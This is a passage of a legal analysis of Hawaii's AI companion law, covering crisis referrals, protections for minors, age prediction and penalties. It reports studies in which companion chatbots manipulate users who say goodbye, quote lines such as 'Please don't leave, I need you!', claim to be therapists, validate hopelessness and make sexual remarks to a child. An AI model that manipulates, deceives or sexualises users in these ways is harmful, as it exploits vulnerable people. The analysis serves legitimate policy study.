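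Those models are now old. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026, including versions of GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each of the 2,550 scripted conversations began with a statement adapted from the Columbia scale, ranging from a wish to be dead to an intention to act that day. The chatbots recommended outside help in 99.7% of first replies.

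The simulated user then refused the help up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help at the first refusal, continuing through an average of 0.01 refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through 9.94. Eight chatbots stopped at the first refusal at least half the time. In all five product lines with two versions in the test, the newer version stopped sooner, although the difference was tiny for both Claude lines.

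A chatbot that keeps referring a user to help does not necessarily provide good care. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral but asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies to refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 asked in all of them. But chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. After one refusal, Claude Opus 5 replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

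Nearly every chatbot in this test would have met the Act's referral duty in its first reply, and the Act does not specify what should happen after a user declines a referral. But the researchers tested explicit statements of suicidal thoughts, not hints, and they reached the models through a programming interface, without the instructions and banners that a consumer app may add. Common Sense Media (2026) tested the Claude app in March and found that it did not give in when users pushed back. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports less favorable research, in which chatbots recognized distress well but frequently failed to refer users to help.

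*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) covers companion apps, which Nepal and colleagues did not test. The researchers, mostly from Singapore's media and technology regulator, compared Character.AI and Replika with four general assistants in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A language model played six characters, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. GPT-5.4 then checked every reply for nine harmful behaviors, such as validating hopeless beliefs, minimizing the risk or discouraging human contact.

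| System | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behavior |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The gap in referrals was even wider. Liao and colleagues found crisis-referral coverage of 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general assistants. The apps were also worse at recognizing more serious danger. The three Character.AI personas fully recognized the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% of those about a suicide plan.

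These results are the best evidence for the conferees' decision to regulate companions specifically, though Grok 4.3, a general assistant that the Act probably doesn't cover in its default form, did about as badly. The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behavior, but a language model from the same company as one of the tested systems applied them. The simulated users were also set in Singapore and sometimes wrote in Singlish, which may have confused some products. Even so, if a companion in Hawaii offered referrals as rarely as these apps did, its operator would struggle to show that it had made reasonable efforts.

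### Whether people follow referrals

None of these tests measured how a referral affects a real person, and research from other settings suggests that many people would not act on one. Nepal and colleagues cite a trial of online advertisements in which only a minority of people who saw crisis line information while searching about suicide called. Many patients discharged from emergency care after a suicidal crisis don't attend follow-up appointments. Programs that promote help-seeking have improved people's attitudes toward it but, on average, have not made them more likely to seek help. People with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek it.

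Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear police involvement or involuntary hospitalization, and that others don't know helplines exist. The primer also cites research showing that a "warm handoff" works significantly better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression or anxiety. In a warm handoff, a provider personally connects the patient to further care, whereas a phone number on a screen is closer to an electronic referral.

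A companion could do more than display a number. Suicide prevention courses for the general public teach people to ask directly about suicide, persuade someone at risk to accept help and connect them to it. Persuasion includes finding out what stands in the way, such as cost, shame or fear of the police. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested asked about such barriers in only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help.

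The Act permits this approach because a protocol "includes but is not limited to" referral. But an operator that only displays the 988 number has probably met its duty, and the annual count of referrals will not show whether anyone called.

### When a protocol cuts off support

Aloha Independent Living Hawaii was worried about support being blocked. Its testimony, submitted for the same April hearing as testimony from the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General, said that many disabled residents rely on conversational AI to communicate, find information and advocate for themselves. It also wanted people with disabilities to be consulted on implementation. The Act does not address either point.

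The concern is realistic. A disabled woman might use her AI companion to draft a message to her doctor about past self-harm. If the classifier flags the draft and the software ends the conversation, she loses the tool she was using to get help. In the illustrative example, about 88% of the people flagged would not be at risk, and a system that ended every flagged chat would interrupt all of them.

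Saltz and Leibowicz argue that ending a conversation and displaying a crisis number may not be adequate support, and that abandoning someone in a crisis may be harmful. The State Council on Mental Health told the same hearing that it feared "poorly directed responses" could reinforce isolation.

The Act does not require operators to stop a conversation, whereas a California bill would require a pause after two credible crisis expressions within 72 hours (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). But the Act does not prohibit operators from stopping a conversation either, and a company worried about penalties may see that as the safest legal option. The legislature could have made this less likely by adding that a referral should not, by itself, end the conversation.

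### Claims to be a therapist

The Act bans a companion from indicating that it is designed to provide professional mental health care, but the companion may still help a user, for example by talking her through a breathing exercise. Telling a user that she doesn't need a counselor is bad advice, but it isn't clearly a claim to provide professional care. Liao and colleagues found that such substitution for professional care increased more than any other harmful behavior when simulated users moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan.

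The House removed the words "knowingly or intentionally" from the ban, so the state does not have to prove what the operator knew or intended, only that it caused or programmed the statement. That is easy to show if the operator wrote a persona called "Dr. Maya, your licensed therapist", and harder if a user wrote the persona and the operator only hosted it.

Such personas are common enough that *No license required* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) tested five therapy-themed chatbots on Character.AI. The company could argue that users know the personas are fictional and that it did not program their claims. The state could answer that the company's model generates every sentence, and that the company causes the claim when it hosts a persona named "Therapist" and lets it claim a license. The state's argument seems stronger, particularly once the company has received complaints. A disclaimer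 beside the chat saying that the persona is fictional would help the company, but it might not be a complete defense because the ban covers "any representation or statement".

### Passing as human in a crisis

The duty to prevent a companion from passing as human applies where a user is "seeking or receiving crisis intervention services". The Act defines crisis intervention as communication intended to give immediate support to a user who mentions suicide or self-harm, which covers much more than contact with a hotline. The companion's own sympathetic reply might qualify. If so, the man who wrote that he wanted to fall asleep and not wake up would have this protection as soon as the companion gave its first supportive answer.

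For adults, this is the Act's only direct limit on a persona's claims to be human, and it covers only statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe the persona is human. "I'm a real person, and I work the night shift here" could meet that test, but "I'm here for you" would not, even if it encouraged someone to depend on the companion. An operator could comply by having the software drop the persona whenever the classifier detects a crisis, though the user might feel rejected by the sudden change of voice. A gentler option is to keep the tone and have the companion state plainly that it is an AI and that a person is available at 988.

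### Encouraging violence toward others

The last duty covers outputs that encourage a user to cause "serious bodily injury" to another person. The term comes from Hawaii's penal code, where it means injury that creates a substantial risk of death, or that causes serious permanent disfigurement or a long-lasting loss of function in part of the body. A companion's encouragement to shove a classmate would usually not meet that definition. The duty also does not cover violence within a story. In one of the Hawaii girl's role-plays, for example, a fictional boyfriend was physically aggressive toward her character but did not encourage her to hurt anyone.

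A harder case is a companion with a jealous persona that urges a user to attack his former girlfriend. The operator would need reasonable measures to prevent such a reply, even if the companion is speaking in character, because the victim is a real person.

There is little public evidence on how well such measures work. Neither Nepal and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues tested encouragement to harm others. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that its work on context improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases, but by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the gains were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the underlying failure rates, and it measured these gains on difficult test cases for a general assistant. The results still suggest that an operator cannot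 assume a safeguard built for suicide will work equally well for violence.

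## Protections for minors

Subsection (d) of the Act gives operators four duties toward users under eighteen. An operator must withhold certain rewards, prevent its companion from discouraging users from leaving, take reasonable measures against three kinds of sexual output, and offer tools for managing screen time and account settings. All four duties apply only if the operator "knows or has reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. The Act uses nearly identical wording to determine when operators must make special disclosures to minors.

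### What an operator has to know

An operator knows a user's age if the user gives a true date of birth at sign-up. "Reasonable certainty" must cover less direct evidence, such as a conclusion the operator draws from what a user writes. The legislature did not define either term, and the Act does not require operators to ask users their age.

Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance and Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition criticized this gap in testimony for the same April hearing as the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's. They argued that a company could avoid asking about age, ignore strong hints in a child's language and behavior, and then plausibly say it was never reasonably certain the user was a minor. They wanted the duties to apply whenever an operator "should reasonably know in the course of business" that a user is a minor. Under that standard, a court would ask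 what a sensible company would have concluded from the information available to it. Tobin gave the example of a platform whose own data show that many minors use it. But an operator could know that a third of its users are children without knowing which ones, which weakens the example.

Jaisimha also proposed a narrower fix, which was to define "knows" to include every fact and inference the operator already had about a user's age. The definition listed the age on the account, any age the user states in a chat that the operator may access, and any age the operator assigns to the user for marketing or product development. Operators would not have had to collect any new information.

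Under that definition, the case of the Hawaii girl on Character.AI would have been fairly simple, because she had told the program she was a child, and that would have counted even though her account apparently had an adult age. Under the Act, though, a company in a case like hers could reply that no employee read the message, that the registration contradicted it, and that people invent ages in role-play. The state's best answer comes from the Act's definition of an AI companion, which requires a system to retain information from earlier interactions and use it to personalize later ones. If the software stores a user's age as twelve and uses it the following week, the operator can hardly claim that it never received the information. The state would still need more than one stray remark to have strong evidence, such as weeks of conversation about seventh grade.

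The legislature was cautious because it had found that companies should not be made to collect identity documents. Industry groups had raised the same concern in testimony on HB1782, the rival House bill, for a Senate hearing on 2 April (Hawaii Legislature, 2026). CCIA cited a 2022 analysis by France's data protection authority, which examined several ways of verifying age online and found that none met all three of its criteria of sufficient reliability, coverage of the whole population and adequate data protection.

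This is a good argument against making everyone upload a passport, but a much weaker one against Jaisimha's definition, which relied only on information the operator already held. Its strength against the "should reasonably know" standard is somewhere in between, since a company unsure what a court would expect it to know might start checking everyone's age to be safe.

NetChoice claimed at the same hearing that even "reasonable certainty" has this effect. It accepted that HB1782's knowledge standard did not explicitly require age verification, but predicted that companies would screen users anyway to document their good faith. Under the Act, it seems more likely that operators will avoid learning users' ages, as advocates predicted. NetChoice's argument relied on a good-faith defense in HB1782 that the Act does not contain, and an operator that collects no evidence of age faces little risk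 under subsection (d).

### Age prediction and reasonable certainty

A company can find out a user's age in three main ways. It can ask, but children can easily lie. It can check the answer against a document or another outside record, which is more reliable but intrusive. Or it can predict the age from information it already has. Tobin told lawmakers that companies have the technology to predict age, and linked to OpenAI's description of its own approach.

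A company typically builds an age predictor by training a model on accounts whose owners' ages it knows fairly well, so that the model learns patterns that separate minors from adults. Useful signals might include the stated birth date, references to teachers or homework, vocabulary, and hours of activity. The model then estimates the probability that each new user is under 18, and the company treats users above a chosen threshold as minors. Lowering the threshold catches more minors but also mislabels more adults. Mistakes are likely to be most common near age 18, because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old may write in much the same way.

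CCIA told the senators that every method trades accuracy against privacy, but it gave no error rates. A single published rate would not settle the legal question, as a hypothetical predictor shows. Suppose the predictor flags 80% of minors and 5% of adults at its normal threshold, and 50% of minors and 0.5% of adults at a strict one. Each app in the table has 100,000 users.

| App and threshold | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
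|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of users are minors, normal threshold | 16,000 of 20,000 | 4,000 of 80,000 | 80% |
| 5% of users are minors, normal threshold | 4,000 of 5,000 | 4,750 of 95,000 | 46% |
| 20% of users are minors, strict threshold | 10,000 of 20,000 | 400 of 80,000 | 96% |

A flag that is wrong more often than right cannot make an operator reasonably certain, so the operator of the second app could ignore its flags unless it had other evidence. A 96% chance is almost surely enough. A court could decide that 80% is enough or that it isn't, though the word "certainty" suggests that it would require considerably more than even odds. If courts required a probability near 96%, the predictor in this example would leave half of the first app's minors without the protections of subsection (d).

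How a company acts on an age prediction may matter more than the number. A company that places a particular user in a teenage version of its product, such as Gemini's, or shows that user advertisements for teenagers, will struggle to deny that it believed the user was a teenager. But some companies may apply teenage settings as a precaution to anyone whose age is in doubt. Courts should be slow to treat this as an admission, because doing so would give companies a reason to drop the precaution.

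The Act has a similar problem because it does not require operators to predict users' ages. An operator that builds a good predictor takes on duties that a competitor without one can avoid. The second Senate draft of HB1782 would have removed the competitor's advantage by requiring every provider to use age assurance measures "to determine whether a user is a minor", though it did not specify how accurate those measures had to be.

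Predicting users' ages also creates privacy risks. The company has to analyze conversations that may be very intimate, and if it lets adults mislabeled as minors correct the error by sending identification, it still collects documents from some of them.

### Unpredictable rewards

The first duty bars operators from giving a known minor "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" with the intent of increasing engagement. Psychologists call the principle behind such rewards variable reinforcement. Animals and people rewarded after an unpredictable number of actions tend to keep acting at a high, steady rate, and to continue long after the rewards stop. Slot machines work this way, since any pull of the lever might pay out.

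The ban covers an app that awards a teenager bonus gems after a random number of messages, provided the state can prove intent. It does not cover a badge for every seventh consecutive day of use, because the user knows when the badge will arrive, although such a streak can also make it hard to stop. Psychologists distinguish interval schedules, in which rewards depend on elapsed time, from ratio schedules, in which they depend on the number of actions. An operator might therefore argue that a reward after a random number of messages does not come at an "interval". A court would probably reject that argument, because the ordinary meaning of the word covers both.

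Surprise content is harder to classify. A persona might occasionally offer a new photograph of itself, and the state could call this a "similar reward" because the user values it much as a player values points. The phrase would be harder to apply to affection. A companion that is sometimes cool and sometimes intensely loving may keep a teenager writing in the hope of a loving reply, but "points or similar rewards" suggests something the app hands out and perhaps counts.

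This is also the only duty in subsection (d) that requires proof of intent. The most obvious evidence would be internal messages about raising daily use, and the state would usually have to investigate to get them.

The ban on awarding points addresses a real technique, but possibly not the main one that companion chatbots use. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction (2026)* emphasizes other features, including limitless topics and human-like cues that lead users to believe the software cares about them. It describes a loop in which time spent with a chatbot increases emotional reliance, which in turn increases time spent, and an app can sustain that loop without awarding points.

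### Discouraging users from leaving

Under the second duty, an operator must "not allow" its companion to generate outputs "to discourage disengagement" by a known minor. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied such outputs directly, examining how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of the conversations in each of three sets included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one. They then tested six popular apps by having a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times on each app and sorted the replies by hand.

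| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, hinting at something the user would miss by leaving, and describing physical restraint. These replies came after only four exchanges, so they seem to be default behavior rather than a response to a long relationship. Flourish's score suggests that a company can avoid them.

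To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to an AI companion built for the study for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. Each person then got either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. People who got the neutral farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average, while those who got the most effective reply stayed for 98. The average number of messages rose from 0.23 to 3.6, and the often repeated claim of a fourteenfold increase in engagement fits only this measure.

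People stayed only a little longer, and enjoyment was not the reason. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the most effective reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies. Among 250 people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one who offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST" when the companion had just pretended to grab their arm.

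The table shows how the Act applies to three of the replies from the experiment, assuming each goes to a user the operator knows is fifteen.

| Reply to "I'm going to head off now" | Average stay afterward | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | 16 seconds | Lawful |
| "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | Disputed, but probably a violation |
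| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | Violation |

The plea is the easiest to condemn because it is a direct request not to leave. The middle reply is harder to judge. It accepts the farewell and makes no demand, so an operator could call it ordinary small talk, yet it kept people more than twice as long as the plea did. Whether it is prohibited depends on the word "to" in "outputs to discourage disengagement". If "to" refers to the output's purpose, the state would have to show that the reply was meant to delay the user, perhaps through training data or a pattern across many conversations. If it refers to the effect, the experiment is good evidence. A court could find a violation on either reading if the companion regularly had "one more thing" to say when users were leaving and rarely at other times.

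Commercial pressure gives companies a reason to drop the pleas but is unlikely to make them drop the hooks. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 adults the same farewells and asked how they would react. The plea made people much more likely to say they would abandon the app, criticize it to others or hold the company liable. The hook had no significant effect on any of these, although people recognized it as somewhat manipulative.

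A separate experiment with 1,160 adults found that the hook worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. None of this research involved minors, and people who spend fifteen minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot may react differently from a teenager who has used one for months. For example, guilt had no measurable role in the experiment but might matter a lot in a long relationship.

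More recently, users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do (2026)* described pressure to keep talking that began before they said goodbye. They reported that their companions ended every turn with another question. When one man wrote that he felt better after talking about a bad mood, which might have been a natural place to stop, the companion asked him to describe the feeling further. Another man's companion cheerfully sent him off to school but said it wanted to hear that night how everything had gone.

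The Act's wording is broad enough to cover some of the endless questions, because it does not require the user to have said goodbye. The second Senate draft of HB1782 was narrower. It covered only "personalized outputs" that discouraged users from leaving after they had expressed an intent to stop, and only if the provider knowingly allowed them. The resemblance suggests that the conferees on SB3001 took the rule from that draft and removed its limits. Nearly every conversation involves questions, however, so a court would need some sign that particular ones served to keep the user from leaving. The invitation to report back in the evening probably falls outside the rule, because it encourages users to return rather than discouraging them from leaving.

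The rule's breadth could cause problems in emergencies. Suppose a girl tells her AI companion that she wants to die and then writes "goodbye". A good reply would urge her to stay in the chat until she has contacted someone, which literally discourages disengagement. The last House draft, HD3, expressly protected "safety-oriented responses intended to de-escalate harm". The conferees deleted that sentence along with the limits it qualified, then added the stricter rule on leaving. A court would almost certainly reconcile the rule with the Act's crisis protocol and excuse the reply, but without an explicit exception, an operator's lawyers could still worry about it.

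### Sexual content

The third duty requires reasonable measures to prevent three kinds of output to a known minor:

- visual material of sexually explicit conduct
- direct statements that the user should engage in such conduct
- statements that sexually objectify the user, meaning sexual comments about the user's body or appearance

The Act uses the definition of sexually explicit conduct from federal law on the sexual exploitation of children. That definition covers actual or simulated sexual acts and lascivious display of the genitals, so a suggestive but clothed picture of a persona would generally not qualify.

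The rule on objectification fits the Hawaii girl's conversations best. According to a resident's testimony for the April hearing, a chatbot called her "serious and sexy" within minutes. That is a sexual comment about her appearance, and an operator that knew her age would have needed to take reasonable measures to prevent it. The company might argue that the remark was about the character she was playing. That argument is weak if a child plays a version of herself, but stronger if her character is an adult with a different name and body.

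Written sexual scenes are the largest omission. If a persona narrates a scene without urging the user to do anything or commenting on the user's body, the output is not visual, is not a direct statement about what the user should do, and might not objectify the user. HB1782 would have closed this gap because its definition of sexually explicit content included written and audio descriptions of sexual conduct. Many operators will filter such text anyway, because software that blocks one kind of sexual message to minors can usually block others.

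### Tools for users and parents

Finally, operators must make tools available for known minors and their parents or guardians to manage screen time and account settings. These could include a daily limit of forty minutes or a lock after 10 p.m. The Act does not specify whether such limits must be on by default, or whose setting applies if a parent sets forty minutes and the teenager changes it to four hours. If the teenager could override the limit at will, the tool would arguably not let the parent manage screen time as the Act requires.

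Parents also get no right to see conversations or a summary of use. HB1782 would have given them "high-level information" about a minor's use and control over privacy settings. The omission protects teenagers who confide in a companion because they cannot safely talk at home. But if the screen-time tool reports use at all, a parent may see that their daughter spent three hours with a companion without learning that it was playing the role of her boyfriend.

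The legislature heard little about whether families would use these tools. CCIA said that its members already let parents set time limits and block sites, and Google mentioned Family Link, its parental control service, but neither said how many families used them. Surveys of young people available to lawmakers suggested that parents may not know about their children's chatbot use. In McBain and colleagues' latest survey, most of the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told no one. Parents can't set limits on an account they don't know about, and if a child has registered as an adult, the operator may not have to offer the parents any tools.

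William Caron, the resident who quoted the girl's conversations, made a more basic objection in his written testimony on HB1782: "We do not regulate toxic waste by handing parents a Geiger counter." The comparison is unfair to the Act as a whole, which also restricts the product. But it does apply to emotional attachment, where a parent's time limit may be the Act's only effective protection.

### The limits that the conferees deleted

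House Draft 3 (HD3) of the bill would have required reasonable measures against several other kinds of output to known minors. The Hawaii State Legislature's conference report mentions the removal of these requirements in one line, describing them only as "certain representations or engagement techniques", and gives no reason. One possible reason is doubt that the requirements would survive a free speech challenge.

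| HD3's limit | What remains in the Act |
|---|---|
| Claims to be human, unless a disclosure accompanied them | Required notices, and a limit on such claims during a crisis |
| Claims to be sentient, unless a disclosure accompanied them | Nothing specific |
| Suggestions that it could have a romantic or sexual relationship with the minor | Only the three rules on sexual output |
| Techniques designed to foster emotional dependency or prolong use, including simulated exclusivity | Nothing on dependency or exclusivity as such |
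| Artificial rewards | Only points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals |
| Pressure to continue | The rule on leaving, which is stricter than HD3's |
| Claims to provide professional mental health, medical or therapeutic services | A ban for all ages on claims to be designed for mental or behavioral health care, but not other medicine |

The most striking protection dropped from the bill is the one against romance. A persona may tell a girl the operator knows is thirteen that it loves her, that they are a couple and that it dreams about their future, as long as it avoids sexual comments and does not try to stop her logging off. The Hawaii girl's conversations included this kind of romantic pursuit, so the final text does not cover much of the conduct that inspired the bill. Romance is also central to some of these products. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*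 (2025) reports De Freitas's earlier finding that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

The limit on emotional dependency was harder to defend as drafted. HD3 defined dependency as a pattern of interaction in which a minor develops "an excessive emotional reliance" on the service, without explaining how much reliance is excessive. NetChoice asked how the similar wording in HB1782 would apply to a wellness tool that remembers a student was stressed last week and asks how she is now. An operator could not answer confidently from the text. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, replied in effect that chat logs would show whether a company had broken the rules. Logs can show that a chatbot said "I am a real person", but they may not reveal dependency, which develops in the user.

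That objection does not apply to romance or claims of sentience, which can be identified from the wording alone. The conferees could have kept those two limits and dropped the vaguer one on emotional dependency. The Senate's second draft of HB1782 had already taken this approach. It barred representations of romance, independent emotions and attachment to the user, but contained no limit on emotional dependency.

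Common Sense Media told the senators that a law focused on suicide and sexual content would miss most of the documented risks, because such content is often a means of prolonging engagement. Tobin argued that the only way to protect young people was to keep them from becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. The research on farewells partly supports their case, since it shows that companion chatbots use claims of need and affection to hold people's attention. It does not show that this makes people dependent, and the rule on leaving covers the most direct use of those claims.

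When the Hawaii House Democrats announced the final vote, they still promised minors "protections against manipulative engagement techniques", a phrase from HD3 that the conferees had removed. The act allows a companion to pretend to be a friend, even to a child whose age its operator knows. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, reports that a New York law signed since then, in October, requires companies to block harmful features for users under eighteen, including pretending to be a friend.

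## Enforcement and annual reports

The Act contains no enforcement procedure of its own because the conference committee deleted the bill's clause on lawsuits by the state. Subsection (f) treats violations as unfair or deceptive practices under section 480-2 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, so the state's power to sue and the size of the penalties come from chapter 480, which covers consumer protection and antitrust.

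### From a complaint to a lawsuit

If an AI companion never shows a disclaimer or a timed notice to a 14-year-old who gave her real age when she signed up, her father can complain to the Attorney General or to the Office of Consumer Protection (OCP). Both can sue under the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *§480-2 Unfair competition, practices, declared unlawful*. Hawaii is unusual in giving this power to two bodies, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs and Consumer Protection*. Section 480-2 names OCP's director, so the office lost little when the conferees deleted the bill's own clause about OCP.

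The state would then need evidence. An investigator could open an account with a teenager's birth date and record what appears on the screen. But the company's records would show whether it knew the girl's age and how many other minors had not received their notices. In its February testimony, the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs, which houses OCP, said a technologist would help the office draft "targeted subpoenas".

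The state would have to prove that the product is an AI companion, that the company is its operator, that the company knew or was reasonably certain of the girl's age, and that the notices were missing. It would not have to prove intent, and section 480-2 does not require it to show that the lawsuit is in the public interest.

Subsection (f) also helps the state by making a missing notice an unlawful practice in itself. In an ordinary deception case, the state must prove that the missing information was material, meaning important to consumers, and that leaving it out tended to mislead them. Under the Act, the state doesn't have to prove either. The materiality requirement caused a long delay in Hawaii's case against the makers of Plavix, an anti-clotting drug. The state's Supreme Court ordered a partial retrial in 2023 because the first judge had decided materiality without a trial.

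The state can also ask a court to order the company to start showing the notices, which might help the girl more than a fine would. Under *§480-15.1 Penalty* of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, a company that disobeys such an order owes between $500 and $10,000 for each violation, and each day of disobedience counts separately. The Act does not give operators a grace period to fix a problem before the state sues.

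The Act almost certainly covers only conduct since 14 July 2026, when it took effect. Hawaii's Supreme Court has refused to apply an earlier change to section 480-2 retroactively because the legislature had not clearly intended that. The state therefore could not use the Act to penalize Character.AI for the conversations senators saw in January. It would instead have to argue that the company's conduct was already unfair or deceptive under the general law.

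### What 5,000 violations could cost

The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *§480-3.1 Civil penalty* sets a fine of $500 to $10,000 for each violation of section 480-2. The last House draft, HD3, had its own clause allowing $1,000 per violation up to $1 million per operator, or actual damages if they were greater. For 5,000 violations, the results are very different:

| Rule | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
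| HD3's clause | 5,000 × $1,000 = $5 million, reduced by the cap | $1 million, unless actual damages were greater |
| Chapter 480, minimum | 5,000 × $500 | $2.5 million |
| Chapter 480, maximum | 5,000 × $10,000 | $50 million |

Neither the Act nor chapter 480's penalty section caps total penalties. The cap in HD3's deleted clause may never have protected operators much. HD3 also made violations unfair or deceptive practices, and chapter 480's penalties add to those in other laws, so the state could have sought penalties under both the clause and chapter 480. An operator would have argued that the legislature meant the specific cap to control, but deleting the clause settled that argument in the state's favor.

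The number of violations is much harder to determine. Suppose the companion showed no notices to 50 known minors in Hawaii, and each used it once a day for 100 days.

| Way of counting | Violations | Possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| Each minor counts once | 50 | $25,000 to $500,000 |
| Each day counts once | 100 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Each session counts once | 5,000 | $2.5 million to $50 million |

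Chapter 480 makes each day of a violation a separate violation, so the state has a good argument against the first method. The chapter does not specify whether failing to show a notice to 50 users on the same day counts as one violation or 50.

The best local guide is the penalty decision in the Plavix case, the Hawaii First Circuit Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2024). The drug's makers had failed to warn that it worked poorly or not at all for many patients, particularly those of East Asian or Pacific Island ancestry. The judge counted 834,012 violations, one for every prescription filled or refilled, because each came with a deceptive label, and set the penalty at $1,000 per violation. The companies wanted to count only patients whose bodies could not process the drug properly, but the judge refused because the companies had withheld the warning from everyone.

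The judge used a different method for the companies' unfair conduct, which included suppressing research into the problem. The judge fined each of the two groups of defendants $10,000 a day for about 4,100 days, or $82 million in all. The fines for both kinds of conduct totaled about $916 million.

If courts followed this approach, the number of violations would depend on which duty was breached. A missing notice resembles a defective label, so the state could reasonably count sessions. Failing to adopt a suicide protocol is more like failing to do research, which suggests counting days. Courts might also count days for duties to take "reasonable measures", because the violation is the lack of measures and the bad replies are evidence of it. But the Act directly prohibits outputs that discourage a known minor from leaving, so a court could count every such reply, and a popular companion might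 produce thousands in a week.

If a court counted each day that an annual report was late as a separate violation, the penalty for filing 90 days late would be between $45,000 and $900,000.

After counting the violations, the court chooses a penalty for each one within the range. In the Plavix case, the judge considered the defendants' good or bad faith, the injury to the public, the benefit to the companies, the need to uphold the enforcing agency's authority, and the companies' ability to pay. The last factor could help a small startup, but the $500 minimum limits how much. If a software bug hid the notice in 5,000 sessions and the court counted each session as a violation, even a one-person company would owe at least $2.5 million. A sympathetic judge might avoid this by counting days instead.

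The Plavix decision does not bind other courts, and the companies appealed it, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amicus Brief Hawaii v. Bristol Myers Squibb Co* shows. But the judge's method of counting has support in federal decisions that counted each letter in a mass mailing and each broadcast of a commercial. The judge relied partly on those decisions, and under section 480-2, Hawaii courts must consider federal decisions on unfair and deceptive practices.

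### Whether the state has the staff

The Act adds to OCP's work but does not include the $450,000 the office requested for a technologist, an attorney and an investigator. The legislature could still pay for these posts through the state budget.

The shortage matters less for disclaimers, which anyone can check by opening an account, than for the suicide protocol. To show that an operator's methods of measuring suicidal ideation are not evidence-based, the state would have to examine a classifier's thresholds, error rates and test data. OCP told senators that a technologist would help its attorneys and investigators understand how AI systems work and evaluate technical evidence. Without that help, the office will probably concentrate on violations that are visible on a screen, although a failure in the suicide protocol could do much more harm.

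The Attorney General can also hire outside lawyers. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that a deceptive marketing case against several drug companies was still the state's own action even though private lawyers were conducting it. Private firms are more likely to be interested in suing a large company that could owe millions than a small app with a few hundred users in Hawaii.

Cases against large companies can also be slow. The state began the Plavix case in 2014, and the judge issued the second penalty decision ten years later. A companion app could change its model many times or shut down in that period.

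### Whether families can sue

A consumer injured by an unfair or deceptive practice in Hawaii can normally sue without waiting for the state to act. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *§480-13 Suits by persons injured; amount of recovery, injunctions* entitles a successful consumer to $1,000 or three times the damages, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees. Consumers can also ask a court to stop the practice. Hawaii's Supreme Court has held that they can sue without having bought anything, which could help people who use a free AI companion.

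A user of an AI companion probably cannot claim damages under section 480-13 by arguing that the operator broke the Act and that this was automatically an unfair or deceptive practice. Subsection (f)'s main sentence might have allowed every user to make that claim if it stood alone, so Google had some reason to call it a private right of action. But the rest of the subsection says that courts must not interpret the Act as "creating a private right of action to enforce this section". That might not have been enough by itself, since a consumer could reply that section 480-13 had created the right long before. However, the subsection also says that the Act does not "support a private right of action under any other law".

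The legislature made the opposite choice in the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *§480F-6 Penalties*, which also treats violations of its chapter as unfair or deceptive practices but expressly allows consumers to seek the remedies in section 480-13.

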